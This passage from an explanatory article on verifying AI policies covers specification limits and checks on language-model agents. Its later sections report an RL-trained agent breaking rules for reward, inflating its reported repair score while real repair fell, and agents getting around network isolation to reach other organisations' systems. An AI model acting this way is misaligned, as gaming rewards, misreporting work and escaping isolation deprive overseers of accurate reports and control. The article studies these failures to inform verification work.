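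The three approaches work best together. The error bound specifies how much error the proof can tolerate, the robust model covers known uncertainty, and the monitor checks whether the real system stays within both. None of them helps if the environment changes in a way that the sensors do not measure.

### Requirements that nobody has written down

Traditional software verification often proves functional correctness, meaning that a program computes exactly the function it should. Landers and Doryab point out that this does not suit neural networks, because people use them for tasks whose correct function nobody can write down. Engineers instead choose particular properties to verify, so a proof that the robot reaches the dock without hitting anything does not cover whether it blocks a fire door on the way or crushes the parcel. An LTL formula can refer only to facts that the model records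 about each state, so it cannot forbid blocking the fire door if the model does not record whether the door is blocked.

"Drives considerately" is much harder. An engineer could start with signal temporal logic, which Manganaris and colleagues describe as an extension of LTL with measured quantities and time limits. For example,

□_[0,60] (gap ≥ 2)

requires a gap of at least two seconds to the car in front throughout the next minute. The logic also measures how well a run satisfies the requirement. If the smallest gap is 2.3 seconds, the margin is 0.3.

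But a driver can keep this gap and still refuse to let anyone merge. If the engineer adds a rule that merging cars must get in within ten seconds, the policy might stop on a fast road to obey it. A considerate driver might also break the first rule briefly to make room for an ambulance. More rules would fix these cases, but the engineer couldn't show that the list was complete, because "considerate" has no accepted definition, and neither does "helpful". A verifier can show that a policy follows the rules, but only people can judge whether the rules capture what they meant.

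Even defining safety takes this kind of judgement. Bragg and Habli outline a safety argument whose main claim is that the system is "acceptably safe", and note that someone must first define that phrase for the system and its environment. People may want different trade-offs between safety, privacy and liberty, and the developers have to decide whose values count.

These difficulties affect only some requirements. Docking within 200 steps or staying within a budget is easy to write down, and a proof of either can be exactly what the user needs. The difficulties grow as a policy takes on more open-ended work.

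### Agents built on language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as search engines and code editors. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model with about 4 billion weights. That is about 300,000 times as many as each ACAS Xu network, which has about 13,000. The language model also runs once for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token messages.

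Exact solvers cannot search a system of this size. Some 2025 work applied model checking to language models, but the method needs a finite model of the task and a policy without memory. A typical agent instead bases each action on a growing record of what it has done.

Bounds from test episodes still work for a network of this size. If an agent completes 1,000 independent test tasks without a violation, its violation rate on such tasks is at most 0.3% at 95% confidence. In principle, the 2026 tests by GS and colleagues could certify an agent this way. But a 0.3% rate would allow 3,000 violations in a million tasks, and the bound does not cover later versions of the agent or tasks an attacker designed to make it fail.

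Shen checks the agent's tool calls. Each test environment is a program that records everything the agent does and compares the whole record with written rules. These include safety properties such as a limit on requests to an outside service, counted across all the agent's accounts. In another task, the agent may publish a result only with evidence for the current version. If it publishes with old evidence and updates the evidence later, the violation stays on record.

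In these tasks, the agent can finish the job within the rules, but breaking them earns a higher reward. Shen proves this for each task by calculating an upper limit on the reward for following the rules and giving an example of a rule-breaking run that exceeds it. When such tasks made up a quarter of the training data, an agent trained on reward alone broke the rules for higher reward in 97.9% of runs on one task after 128 updates. In a software repair task, the agent's reported score approached the maximum while actual repair declined. This agent would have scored well under a guarantee on expected reward.

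On 32 new tasks where the evidence requirements changed along the way, subtracting 1 from the training reward for any run with a violation raised the share of runs completed without violations from 53.1% to 89.1%. The agent still did all the real work, but about one run in nine failed.

The check is conclusive for each recorded run but does not prove how the agent will behave in the next one. Engineers could also use such a check as a guard. For example, a counter that blocks the 101st request enforces a limit of 100, no matter how large the language model is. Like other guards, the counter does not show that the agent will finish its work.

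The guard also works only if every request passes through it. Shen cites an incident in which OpenAI agents exploited weaknesses in their infrastructure to get around network isolation and reach other organisations' systems. A proof that assumed perfect isolation would not have applied to those agents.

Finally, someone has to write the rules. Shen's tasks state them explicitly, but users often leave some out. For example, a user might withdraw permission to use an outside service and later restore it for public data only. If the agent resumes its earlier work, it may send private data to the service while completing the task correctly. A check on tool calls can catch this if someone has marked which data is private, but there is no similar mark for whether the agent's work was helpful.
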